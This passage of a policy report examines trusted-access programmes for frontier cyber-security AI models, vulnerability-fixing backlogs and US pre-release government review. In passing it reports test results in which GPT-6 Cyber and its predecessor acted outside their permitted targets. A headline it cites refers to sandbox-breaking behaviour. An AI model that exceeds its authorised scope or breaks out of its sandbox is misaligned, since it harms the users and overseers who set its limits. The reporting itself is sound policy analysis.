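Later versions kept the design. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing the classifiers blocked about 60% fewer cyber security requests on Fable 5.2 than on Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the blocks that disappeared were false alarms, but the drop alone doesn't prove this, because a weaker filter would also block fewer requests.

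### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October Anthropic moved from choosing partners to taking applications through an enlarged Cyber Verification Program. An earlier version offered a single level of access to Opus and Sonnet models. The new one has three tiers, each of which includes recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. How many safeguards are off depends on the user's tier, so it can no longer be inferred from the name "Mythos".

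| Tier | Main permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, though demand has caused delays |
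| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; reviewed with the US government |

The checks in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* become more demanding with each tier. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. A company's in-house testing team that wants Red Team Access must also prove that the company runs a serious security programme, confirm that someone with authority over each system approves the test, and show evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted report.

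Members at every level must follow Anthropic's usage policy, and they may not use the model for mass destruction of data, extortion, election interference or physical damage. By default, they may use it only on their own organisation's systems and for independent bug bounty research. A security firm needs separate approval to use the model for its clients. If it offers a managed service, its staff must operate the model and review the results before the client sees them, so the client cannot give the model instructions.

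The power utility from the earlier example would normally belong in Defense Access, because Anthropic does not treat running critical infrastructure as enough to qualify for the top tier. The hospital could also apply for Defense Access, but it would have to require a second proof of identity at login and, from 15 December, use a phishing-resistant login method. Otherwise, it could hire a firm approved to run a managed service.

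A freelance researcher, however skilled, can join Defense Access but no higher tier. A researcher who set up a company might qualify for one, because the evidence Anthropic accepts from testing firms includes a recent credit in the firm's name in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. They would also need controls such as background checks and organisation-managed devices.

Anthropic may refuse organisations for reasons that have little to do with their competence. The October text of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities, or that a government could compel an organisation to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These worries are reasonable, but Anthropic has to judge an applicant's country and clients, and an outsider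 would find that judgement hard to check.

Existing Glasswing members, which Anthropic had picked in the spring, moved into Specialized Access, the top tier, without a new approval for the models they already used. Newcomers go through a full review.

Some customers outside the programme can now use Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security reports that Claude Enterprise customers can run it through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks fixes. In June, the product ran on the weaker Opus 4.8, according to CyberScoop. A company can limit what people do with a model by limiting the product they use it through, even if it hasn't vetted each of them as a tester.

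### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI's programme was open to a wider group than Glasswing from the start. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note that Trusted Access for Cyber offered specially tuned models to vetted companies and independent professionals, while Glasswing concentrated on large technology firms. By November OpenAI was running tiers for security work under the name Daybreak, and it says "thousands" of professionals take part. Because this figure is for individuals, it cannot be compared directly with Glasswing's 200 organisations.

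Daybreak Blue is the tier for defenders, and Daybreak Red is for authorised offensive work, such as penetration testing and writing exploits. When GPT-6 Astra was released in September, ordinary users did not get its strongest cyber functions, and its safeguards are meant to refuse their requests for advanced attacks. Leon writes in *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber to Find Vulnerabilities Before Hackers Do* that security teams can apply to use Astra through Daybreak Blue, but the tier leaves important restrictions in place.

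*OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports a test that shows how much the access tier matters. Astra under Daybreak Blue refused every task that involved exploiting a remote machine. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI trained further for security work, completed 95% of these tasks and failed only one, which implies about 20 tasks. The test was small and OpenAI's own, but the gap between 0% and 95% is large enough to be clear without precise measurement.

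Much of that difference comes from what each model is permitted to do. On a separate test of attacking websites, which Astra did attempt, it scored 32% and GPT-6 Cyber scored 40.3%. Anthropic's figures show a similar gap. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of a set of 1,829 known flaws, and the generally available Opus 5.5 found 81.3% when the company turned off its safeguards. Trusted users get a more skilful model, but they also gain a great deal from having one that will attempt the work.

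OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers on 5 November and planned to extend it to the rest of that tier over the following weeks. Meanwhile, it opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to the whole tier. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* lists Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco among the early users. By default, API requests must come from approved networks, and OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do. OpenAI also limits requests that could cause severe harm to essential services.

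The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* adds that users face further identity and account checks, and that the model reports to OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. Some of this monitoring guards against the model as well as the user. In the company's tests without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went outside its permitted targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. The break-in at Hugging Face in July showed that vetting customers is not enough if the model might exceed their instructions.

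Press accounts of the November arrangements name GPT-6 Cyber, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, but not GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that solved AISI's hardest range in every run. The tiers matter more with a model this strong, because each step in relaxing the safeguards gives users more capability than it did in the spring.

### How far the word "trusted" can be trusted

Bloomberg News reported on 21 April that several members of a private online chat group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. They reportedly used details leaked from another company. They apparently had not applied to anyone for access, so stricter vetting of Glasswing's partners would not have kept them out.

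A programme has to choose good members and secure every way into the model. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that restricted access creates a valuable target, and that keeping it secure depends on the developer, its contractors and each partner. Many of Anthropic's current conditions address stolen access. For example, under the rules in force until 15 December, Defense Access members must replace the keys their programs use to reach the model at least once every seven days, so that a stolen key soon stops working.

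Some vetting decisions will also be wrong, and the number of errors rises as a programme grows. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that 1% of applicants intend to misuse the model, and that the checks miss 5% of them and wrongly reject 5% of honest applicants. On average, 1 in 2,000 applicants would then be both malicious and admitted (0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005).

| Applicants | Malicious applicants | Malicious applicants admitted, on average | Chance of admitting at least one | Honest applicants rejected |
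|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.1 | About 10% | About 10 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1 | About 63% | 99 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 10 | More than 99.9% | 990 |

In every row, the checks are equally accurate and about 1 in 1,900 of the people admitted is malicious. But the harm depends on how many malicious people are admitted, and with a powerful enough model even one might do unacceptable damage. A developer with 20,000 applicants has to assume that it will admit some.

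Stricter checks would keep out more attackers, but would probably turn away more honest applicants too. Faster checks could let more attackers in. If the larger programme also attracted a higher share of attackers, say 2%, and hurried reviewers missed 10% of them, the number of attackers admitted would rise from 10 to 40.

Some attackers would also be more likely to pass the checks than others. A state could set up a company, register it properly and wait a year before applying, and it might pass checks that stop almost every amateur. An honest organisation can also have a dishonest employee. If 200 organisations each gave 50 people access, and one person in 10,000 misused it, we would expect one case of misuse even if every organisation deserved its place.

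For these reasons, monitoring after admission may matter more than the decision to admit. If monitoring stopped nine of the ten bad actors in the last row before they did harm, one would remain. Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data, but an organisation with an exemption can use the programme internally with no data retained. Anthropic then has to rely on what its systems detect at the time, and has few records to examine if it later suspects an attack. The exemption protects confidential code, which is often what a careful defender is testing, so ending it would remove that protection.

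### Large firms first, small defenders last

Eleven of the richest and most capable organisations in technology and finance headed Glasswing's first list. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, both on the list, were also among the early users of GPT-6 Cyber. Individuals could not apply for a Mythos model through Anthropic's programme until October, six months after the launch. Critics argue that admitting organisations in this order helps those that already had the best defences, while hospitals and town water companies face better-equipped attackers in the meantime.

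Cost widens the differences in access. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. They find that critical infrastructure operators and federal agencies appear less involved in the developers' schemes. They also argue that access is not enough without staff who can build the model into daily work. A small organisation with weak security may fail the entry checks that protect the model from theft.

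The Vanguard USA relays a TechCrunch report that some vetted researchers think the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The complaint has some merit, since those attackers face no identity checks or filters that block their requests.

The developers' first answer is that fixing widely used software protects small defenders too. A hospital runs an operating system, a browser and many open-source components that it did not write, so it benefits when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw in them. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer small defenders other help. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, and wider access to Mythos 5 through security companies. OpenAI is backing a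 $1 billion programme to subsidise government agencies and providers of essential services that have limited resources.

This is a good argument for giving the makers of common software early access. It is a weaker argument for making small organisations wait, because a hospital that runs day and night can't restart its machines whenever a patch arrives. Many break-ins also exploit how an organisation has set up its systems. The 2025 framework examines five cases of attacks on critical infrastructure, including the Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021 and the attacks on Ukraine's power grid, and finds that poor configuration was the main or larger problem in all five. Colonial's remote access, for example, lacked a second login check, which even a perfect operating system would not have fixed.

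Small defenders may not need the most restricted models for much of this work. Anthropic's generally available models can review code and sort security alerts, and British officials found that many models scan code about equally well when people design the process carefully. A hospital with an ordinary model and a week of an experienced engineer's time could probably fix more of its weaknesses than one with a Mythos account and nobody to use it. The subsidies will help such places most if they pay for staff as well as usage credits.

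## What partnerships with critical infrastructure have achieved

When a model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, an attacker who finds the same flaw can still use it until the hospital installs a fix. Before that can happen, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real and report it to whoever maintains the code, and the maintainer has to write and test the fix. Publishing the fix can even raise the risk for a while, because attackers can study it to find the flaw.

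Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, judge that frontier AI has so far sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. Developers must test a patch carefully because a bad one can break working systems, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did at airports in 2024. Operators must then test the patch again and find a time when they can interrupt the service to install it.

### What the partners reported

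Mozilla has had the clearest success. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla writes the browser and sends out the updates itself, so it controls almost every step from finding a vulnerability to getting the fix to users.

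Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, used the model to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical severity. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. The 2,000 figure covers only discovery, and "bugs" is a looser category than vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's largest figure, more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, is the hardest to interpret. The company first credits the total to itself and about 50 partners, but later in the same update credits it to the partners alone. The second version is plausible, since Anthropic also says that most partners found hundreds each. It gave no matching total for vulnerabilities fixed. Outsiders could not verify the number of vulnerabilities found because Anthropic was withholding details until users had installed the patches, which is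 normal practice in the industry.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that so few of the flaws had patches. He thought there was "something fishy" about the data and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem.

In three weeks, Claude Security customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using Opus 4.7, a generally available model. Anthropic attributes much of this speed to the companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source projects usually rely on volunteers.

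OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes smaller but more complete results from Europe. The EU agency ENISA used the company's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have published fixes. CERT Polska, a Polish incident response team, found six in the operating system of MikroTik's network routers. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had observed.

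### How many flaws reached a fix

Anthropic has published much more about its own scans of open-source software. Its public dashboard counts every suspected flaw as a "candidate" before anyone has checked it. A "reported" finding has gone to the software's maintainers, and a "patched" one has since been fixed.

| | May | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
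| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 (6.9%) | About 2,550 (9.8%) | 5,087 (13.4%) |
| Patched | 97 (0.4%) | 202 (0.8%) or 421 (1.6%) | 629 (1.7%) |
| Source | Help Net Security | Garrity | Anthropic |

The May figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, the September figures from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November figures from Anthropic (2026). Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities.

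The two September figures for patches come from different records. Besides the dashboard, Anthropic keeps a ledger with a digital fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can later check that the company has not altered the details. Garrity counted 202 fixed findings in the ledger, while the dashboard gave 421. He concluded from the ledger that less than 1% had been fixed. If the dashboard is right, the share is about twice as high, but still very small.

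Both percentages are also based on the assumption that every candidate is a flaw that needs fixing, but nobody outside Anthropic has checked most of them. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the findings they had received by November. This is still low, but most of the shortfall occurs before maintainers know there is anything to fix.

Anthropic pays six outside security firms to check findings. By November they had confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of these had reached maintainers by this route. Some of the rest were duplicates or problems that a maintainer would probably choose not to fix. Others were real, but Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report them.

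Another 3,225 findings, nearly two-thirds of all those reported, went to maintainers without the same independent check. Some maintainers had asked for the raw findings, but this leaves the checking to people who are often volunteers. Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down.

Delay also wastes work. Garrity found 18 cases in which someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. That was good for users, but Anthropic and its reviewers could have spent the time on something else. In June VulnCheck raised the more worrying possibility that attackers would find and exploit some of the flaws still in Anthropic's queue.

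Anthropic reported that a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average. When the company published that figure, Glasswing was about six weeks old and maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. If the average covers only finished repairs, it leaves out the slow ones and understates the typical repair time.

### What counts as serious

By November, the outside firms had confirmed that 94.2% of the model findings they reviewed were real flaws. They may have started with the most promising candidates, so the rate could be lower among the rest. The 94.2% also includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix.

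Garrity doubted an earlier version of this rate because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. This is weak evidence of false alarms because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), editing a finding's details can also cause a withdrawal, since the edited finding gets a new fingerprint and a new entry. Garrity's other example is more troubling, though very small. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, confirmed only one of five findings from Mythos as a vulnerability.

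There is much less agreement on how serious the flaws are. Of the findings in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. In Anthropic's May review, reviewers checked 1,752 findings that Mythos had placed in the top two grades and kept 62.4% there.

Help Net Security compared ratings for 27 published flaws, using figures from the software security company Echo. Mythos had rated eight of them critical, but only one kept that rating after review by maintainers and independent scorers. For one flaw, Mythos described an attacker taking control of work across a shared system, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal login to exploit it. A model that reads only the source code cannot easily determine who holds such logins or how people have set up the software.

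### How a backlog grows

In an imaginary programme, a model finds 1,000 candidate flaws a week, reviewers check 200, and 90% of those prove real. Maintainers therefore receive 180 confirmed flaws a week but have time to fix only 50. The table shows the position after 26 weeks, ignoring delays between steps, and how it changes when one rate changes.

| Weekly rates | Fixed | Confirmed but not fixed | Not yet checked |
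|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 found, 200 checked, up to 50 fixed | 1,300 | 3,380 | 20,800 |
| Discovery doubles to 2,000 | 1,300 | 3,380 | 46,800 |
| Checking doubles to 400 | 1,300 | 8,060 | 15,600 |
| Repair doubles to 100 | 2,600 | 2,080 | 20,800 |
| Repair capacity rises to 200 | 4,680 | 0 | 20,800 |

A better model finds 26,000 more candidate flaws but does not increase the number fixed. Adding reviewers mostly moves the backlog from reviewers to maintainers. At first, only faster repair makes users safer, but once maintainers can fix 180 flaws a week, checking becomes the slowest step and adding repair staff no longer helps.

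Anthropic's own totals follow a similar pattern, rising by roughly 640 candidates, 150 reports and 23 patches a week between 22 May and 2 November. These rates are approximate, partly because the company removed duplicates from its November count of reports.

The order of repairs matters as well. Suppose that one in ten of the confirmed flaws in the example is dangerous, or 18 a week. If maintainers choose 50 of the 180 at random, they will fix about five dangerous ones. If they double their capacity and still choose at random, they will fix about ten. With their original capacity and a perfect ranking, they could fix all 18 and 32 others. Real rankings are imperfect, and a model that rates nine findings in ten as serious gives maintainers almost no help in choosing.

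### Who pays, who sees the findings and who must act

Banks were among the first to get help. JPMorganChase was one of Glasswing's launch partners, and Ee and Kraprayoon note that the US Treasury urged major banks to test their systems before Mythos became public. A large bank can pay for its own repairs and see the findings from its own tests. The Treasury's request did not oblige banks to fix anything, but bank supervisors can already demand repairs.

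Banks can also use Mythos Preview for more than scanning code. At one Glasswing bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

In June, Glasswing added organisations in more than 15 countries and gave more attention to power, water, healthcare and communications, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026). AI Productivity noted that many of the new members supply software that runs inside government systems. A supplier can write one fix for hundreds of customers, but its agreement with Anthropic cannot oblige those customers to install it.

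Anthropic had already worked on water systems with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes how researchers there used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a treatment plant in far less time than a human expert would have needed. The work was only a proof of concept, but this approach could let operators rehearse attacks more often without risking the water supply.

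The largest financial commitment is OpenAI's $1 billion programme, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced in September. OpenAI promises subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships. Mynavi News' *OpenAIが重要インフラ向けサイバー防御に10億ドル投じる「Daybreak for Frontline Defenders」を発表* (2026) reports that the company expects recipients to use the support over six months. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI had already given affected states and operators up to $1 million worth of credits, access and technical help. They used it to review code and settings, develop patches and check that the fixes worked.

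Part of the $1 billion is a discount on OpenAI's own products, so the pledge does not add $1 billion to utilities' budgets. The programme also includes a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat information among American state and local bodies. The pilot will give a first group of public sector and water system staff guided training and hands-on assistance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* (2026).

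Many small operators will never use the models directly. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes building them into products and services that defenders already use, and by September there were more than 35 such products and services. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* warns that this approach gives security providers more of the responsibility for oversight. A provider that serves 200 hospitals may see the weaknesses of all of them, which makes it worth attacking.

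**Open-source projects** have the least money and serve the most users. Anthropic pays for its scans and the outside reviewers, and works with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that helps maintainers process reports. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced the $35 million fund in August. Anthropic and its reviewers normally see a finding first, followed by the maintainer and then, after a disclosure period, the public. Volunteer maintainers have no general duty to write fixes, so paying for their time probably does more good than another scan.

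The government clearinghouse, which the Treasury leads under the June executive order, could help most by ranking flaws and identifying duplicate reports. If a bank, a utility and an AI developer all report the same flaw, a shared record would save them from investigating it three times. Officials could also tell them which flaws attackers were already using. The record would need strong protection, because foreign intelligence services would want to steal a list of serious unpatched flaws.

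The clearinghouse cannot pay a hospital to replace old equipment unless Congress provides the money. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress fund security work by open-source developers, small businesses and local utilities. It also recommends that Congress require, or at least strongly encourage, checks of government and civilian networks. It finds that current security rules for infrastructure are fragmented and struggle to keep up with the technology.

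### Proposals for reaching more defenders

Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which gains time but doesn't cure anyone. They want a programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. The government would decide which defenders need help first, pay to turn models into tools that suit them, and send engineers to help install those tools.

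UPGRADE, a programme run by the US health research agency ARPA-H, is investing more than $40 million in tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. One of its teams is building digital copies of whole hospitals so that engineers can test a patch without disrupting a patient's ventilator. Water utilities, ports and electricity grids might be able to use the same approach.

The vaccine comparison has limits because a manufacturer can make millions of doses of one vaccine, but two water plants may run different equipment with different settings, so each may need its own fix. Local engineers therefore matter more to the plan than the comparison suggests.

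Kraprayoon also co-wrote the memo on differential access, so the two proposals are not independent. That memo adds that federal agencies own a lot of custom software, which company programmes cannot easily cover because only the government can take responsibility for finding and fixing its flaws. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want agencies to use AI for this work. They also propose tools that recommend other protections when an operator cannot install a patch, which seems more realistic than asking every operator to fix every flaw.

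OpenAI would put more weight on legal duties. In its October blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it asks governments to require AI developers, companies that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. It also asks for investment in fixing old problems such as insecure software and weak access controls. A voluntary programme helps the organisations that join, but the most neglected ones may never apply. OpenAI would gain customers if more defenders bought advanced AI, but the argument for legal duties does not depend on whose model they use.

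*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) cautions against adopting AI faster than operators can protect it. It compares the present to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems they still have. An AI error at a bank may cause a needless fraud alert, whereas an error in a control system could cut off power or water. As AI replaces staff, fewer people may be left who can step in if it fails. AI also depends on critical infrastructure, because its data centres need power, water and communications.

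Their warning applies much more to AI that operates a water plant than to AI that scans the plant's software. If the scanning service stops, the engineers lose a useful tool but the pumps keep working. If the plant cannot treat water without the model, a fault or a withdrawal of access becomes an emergency. An operator can use AI to scan software without relying on it to run the plant, or at least keep enough trained staff to run the plant by hand.

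### How to tell whether defenders are gaining

A stronger model can find more flaws in code that has not become any less safe, so more discoveries would not prove much. Repeatedly scanning the same software with the same model and budget would be more informative. If Mozilla fixed the flaws the model found and later scans found fewer serious ones in the old code, fewer flaws would remain that the model could find.

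For open-source software, Anthropic could publish the share of confirmed serious flaws that maintainers fix within 30 and 90 days, including unfixed flaws in the total. An independent team could check a random sample of the possible flaws that nobody has reviewed. The November report from ENISA and the EU's incident response team, CERT-EU, is a partial example. According to OpenAI, the agencies reviewed 27 software projects with several AI models, and maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible issues they had assessed.

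Installing fixes is harder to measure but matters more. In *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*, Alspach (2026) reported uneven progress across the industry. Operators could report what share of their equipment still has a known serious flaw a month after the fix appears. If that share fell at large firms but not at water utilities, the benefits would not be reaching the operators that need them most.

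The best evidence that these partnerships work would be fewer successful attacks at organisations that received help than at similar ones that did not. The MS-ISAC pilot could provide some of this evidence if organisers admitted utilities in random order and compared the early group with those still waiting. Serious attacks are rare, so a small pilot might have to compare repair times and results from authorised test attacks instead. Investigators should also check whether attackers used flaws that defenders had already found and reported to a developer or maintainer, but that had not been fixed in time.

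## Review by security agencies before release

Early access helps defenders most while attackers lack a comparable model, so its value depends largely on when the developer puts each new model on general sale. Developers decided that for themselves until June 2026, when President Trump invited them, in Executive Order 14409, to let security agencies examine the strongest models before general sale. His administration has not published the detailed rules, so the text of the order is the best evidence of how the review should work.

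### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework under which developers could submit models to the government.

A model that reaches a set threshold on the tests becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director can both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The wording allows that reading but does not require it, because "such a determination" could refer to the threshold, to the designation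 of a particular model, or to both.

While a model is still in development, its developer can ask whether the government would count it as covered. If it would, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect the developer's trade secrets. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners" to get the model early, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

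The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to give the model to its other trusted partners, although many press accounts describe them as a wait before public release. The public usually gets a model later than the partners do, according to *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick. If a developer handed over a finished model on 1 September, the government could study it until 1 October. If the partners then had it to themselves for six weeks, the public would get it on 12 November, 72 days after the review began. An earlier proposal gave the government 90 days, which would have made the same timetable 132 days long.

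Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This protects developers less than it seems to, because section 5 preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore still use its export rules, as it did ten days later. Section 5 also rules out any new right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that felt forced into a review could not sue over section 3(c) alone. It would have to show that officials had broken some other law.

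### What is known of the secret framework

The government has confirmed very little. On 3 August an unnamed White House official said the framework had been complete by the 1 August deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the official also said the administration was talking to "many more" firms than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had commented on a draft. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported the same confirmation without details. The order classifies the tests but not the framework, but the official said the White House does not have to "broadcast" a document just because it is unclassified.

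Unnamed people familiar with the process, many of them briefed on a White House meeting with industry on 4 August, have described the framework's contents. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but does not clearly define either term. Fortune (2026) reports that officials want models as close to launch-ready as possible, and that people from several agencies will run the reviews.

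These accounts are consistent, but several may come from the same few people, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Asking for launch-ready models makes sense if reviewers want to examine the safeguards as well as the model. But it is expensive for developers, who lose sales every day they hold back a finished product.

Axios' sources said that the framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. A day later, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told industry they were considering extending it to open-weight models. Semafor relayed a Politico report that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from American developers and exempt cheaper ones.

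The order defines a covered model by its cyber capability alone, so it does not require this exemption. Exempting models whose weights are already public is reasonable, because a review can no longer control who has them. But the case for review before release is stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because the developer cannot withdraw published weights later.

A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China does not care about. American open-weight developers presumably do care, so this does not explain why the framework leaves them out. Competition with China may explain it better. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wrote on LinkedIn that a voluntary framework that covers only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty"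 on a handful of companies, TechCentral.ie reported.

### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

Before the framework existed, OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 had already tested whether government review was voluntary. On 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models, OpenAI launched the series to a small group only. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the government had requested a limited preview and that OpenAI had told it who was taking part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" because the company had been planning an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day.

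It is less clear how closely the government controlled the list of users. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the first users as entities vetted by the federal government, and PYMNTS reported that the administration would initially decide who got access. OpenAI's own wording implies less government control. Officials have far more power when a company submits customers one by one and waits for approval than when it shares a list as a courtesy. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) puts the approved list at roughly 100 organisations by early August. Nobody had published the criteria for joining it by then.

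No known legal order compelled OpenAI to agree, but Anthropic's shutdown could have given it a reason to, even without a threat from any official. The limited preview delayed OpenAI's public launch by 13 days, while Anthropic's shutdown lasted 19. Counting only days lost, a developer would do better to refuse such a request unless refusal carried more than a 68% chance of a similar shutdown (13 ÷ 19). But a shutdown also cuts off customers who already rely on the model. If each day of shutdown did three times as much damage as a day's delay before launch, which is an invented but plausible figure, agreeing would be the better choice once that chance exceeded about 23% (13 ÷ 57).

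On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) repeats the report and adds that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary". Both accounts could be true, because a company may be free to stay out of a programme in which officials choose the users. The rules Anthropic published in October require joint review with the government only in its top tier, which suggests either that CNBC's sources overstated the government's control or that this control had since narrowed.

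Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, as Forlini notes, and it did not complain of a delay.

### The argument that this is licensing in practice

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in August that the government now licenses frontier models in all but name. He made the case again in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare. Some on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted on 26 June, calls the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

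Conner starts from the claim that the government sets the standards a model must meet. The order can also fairly be read to mean that the NSA's threshold only selects models for review, and that a model does not have to pass anything. In June, however, the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen the security of its two models before letting them return, so officials had some standard in mind. Developers who have not seen the framework cannot know whether a bad result has consequences under it.

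Conner also argues that the government decides who gets a model early. The counterargument is that the order describes a joint choice, and that developers were vetting users for their own reasons well before June. The launch of GPT-5.6 partly supports Conner, because OpenAI narrowed its first group of users at the government's request. It remains unproven whether officials could reject a particular user.

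Conner treats the 8 July "green light" for public release as government approval. The phrase was Axios's, not an official's, and OpenAI said it had chosen to accept a request. Still, a company that holds back a finished product until officials are satisfied is acting as if it needs their permission.

The argument depends most on what would happen to a developer that refused a review. Conner sees the export order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to other developers, and he also points to the Defense Department's attempt to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The best reply is that the export order concerned security fears about models already on sale, and that Anthropic was not known to have refused a review. Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate. No developer is publicly known to have refused a review since, so there is no direct evidence of what would happen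 to one that did.

An article in Just Security objects that the administration could not lawfully impose licensing without a statute, and predicts that courts would quickly block an attempt. De Mooy agrees that officials cannot force companies to hand over their models unless they invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry. But Conner's claim is about what happens in practice, and he accepts that no single step creates a licensing regime. Courts can stop only what someone challenges, and a company that hopes for federal contracts and quick reviews has good reason not to sue. In *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the newsletter writer hightechir likewise attributes the coercion to incentives.

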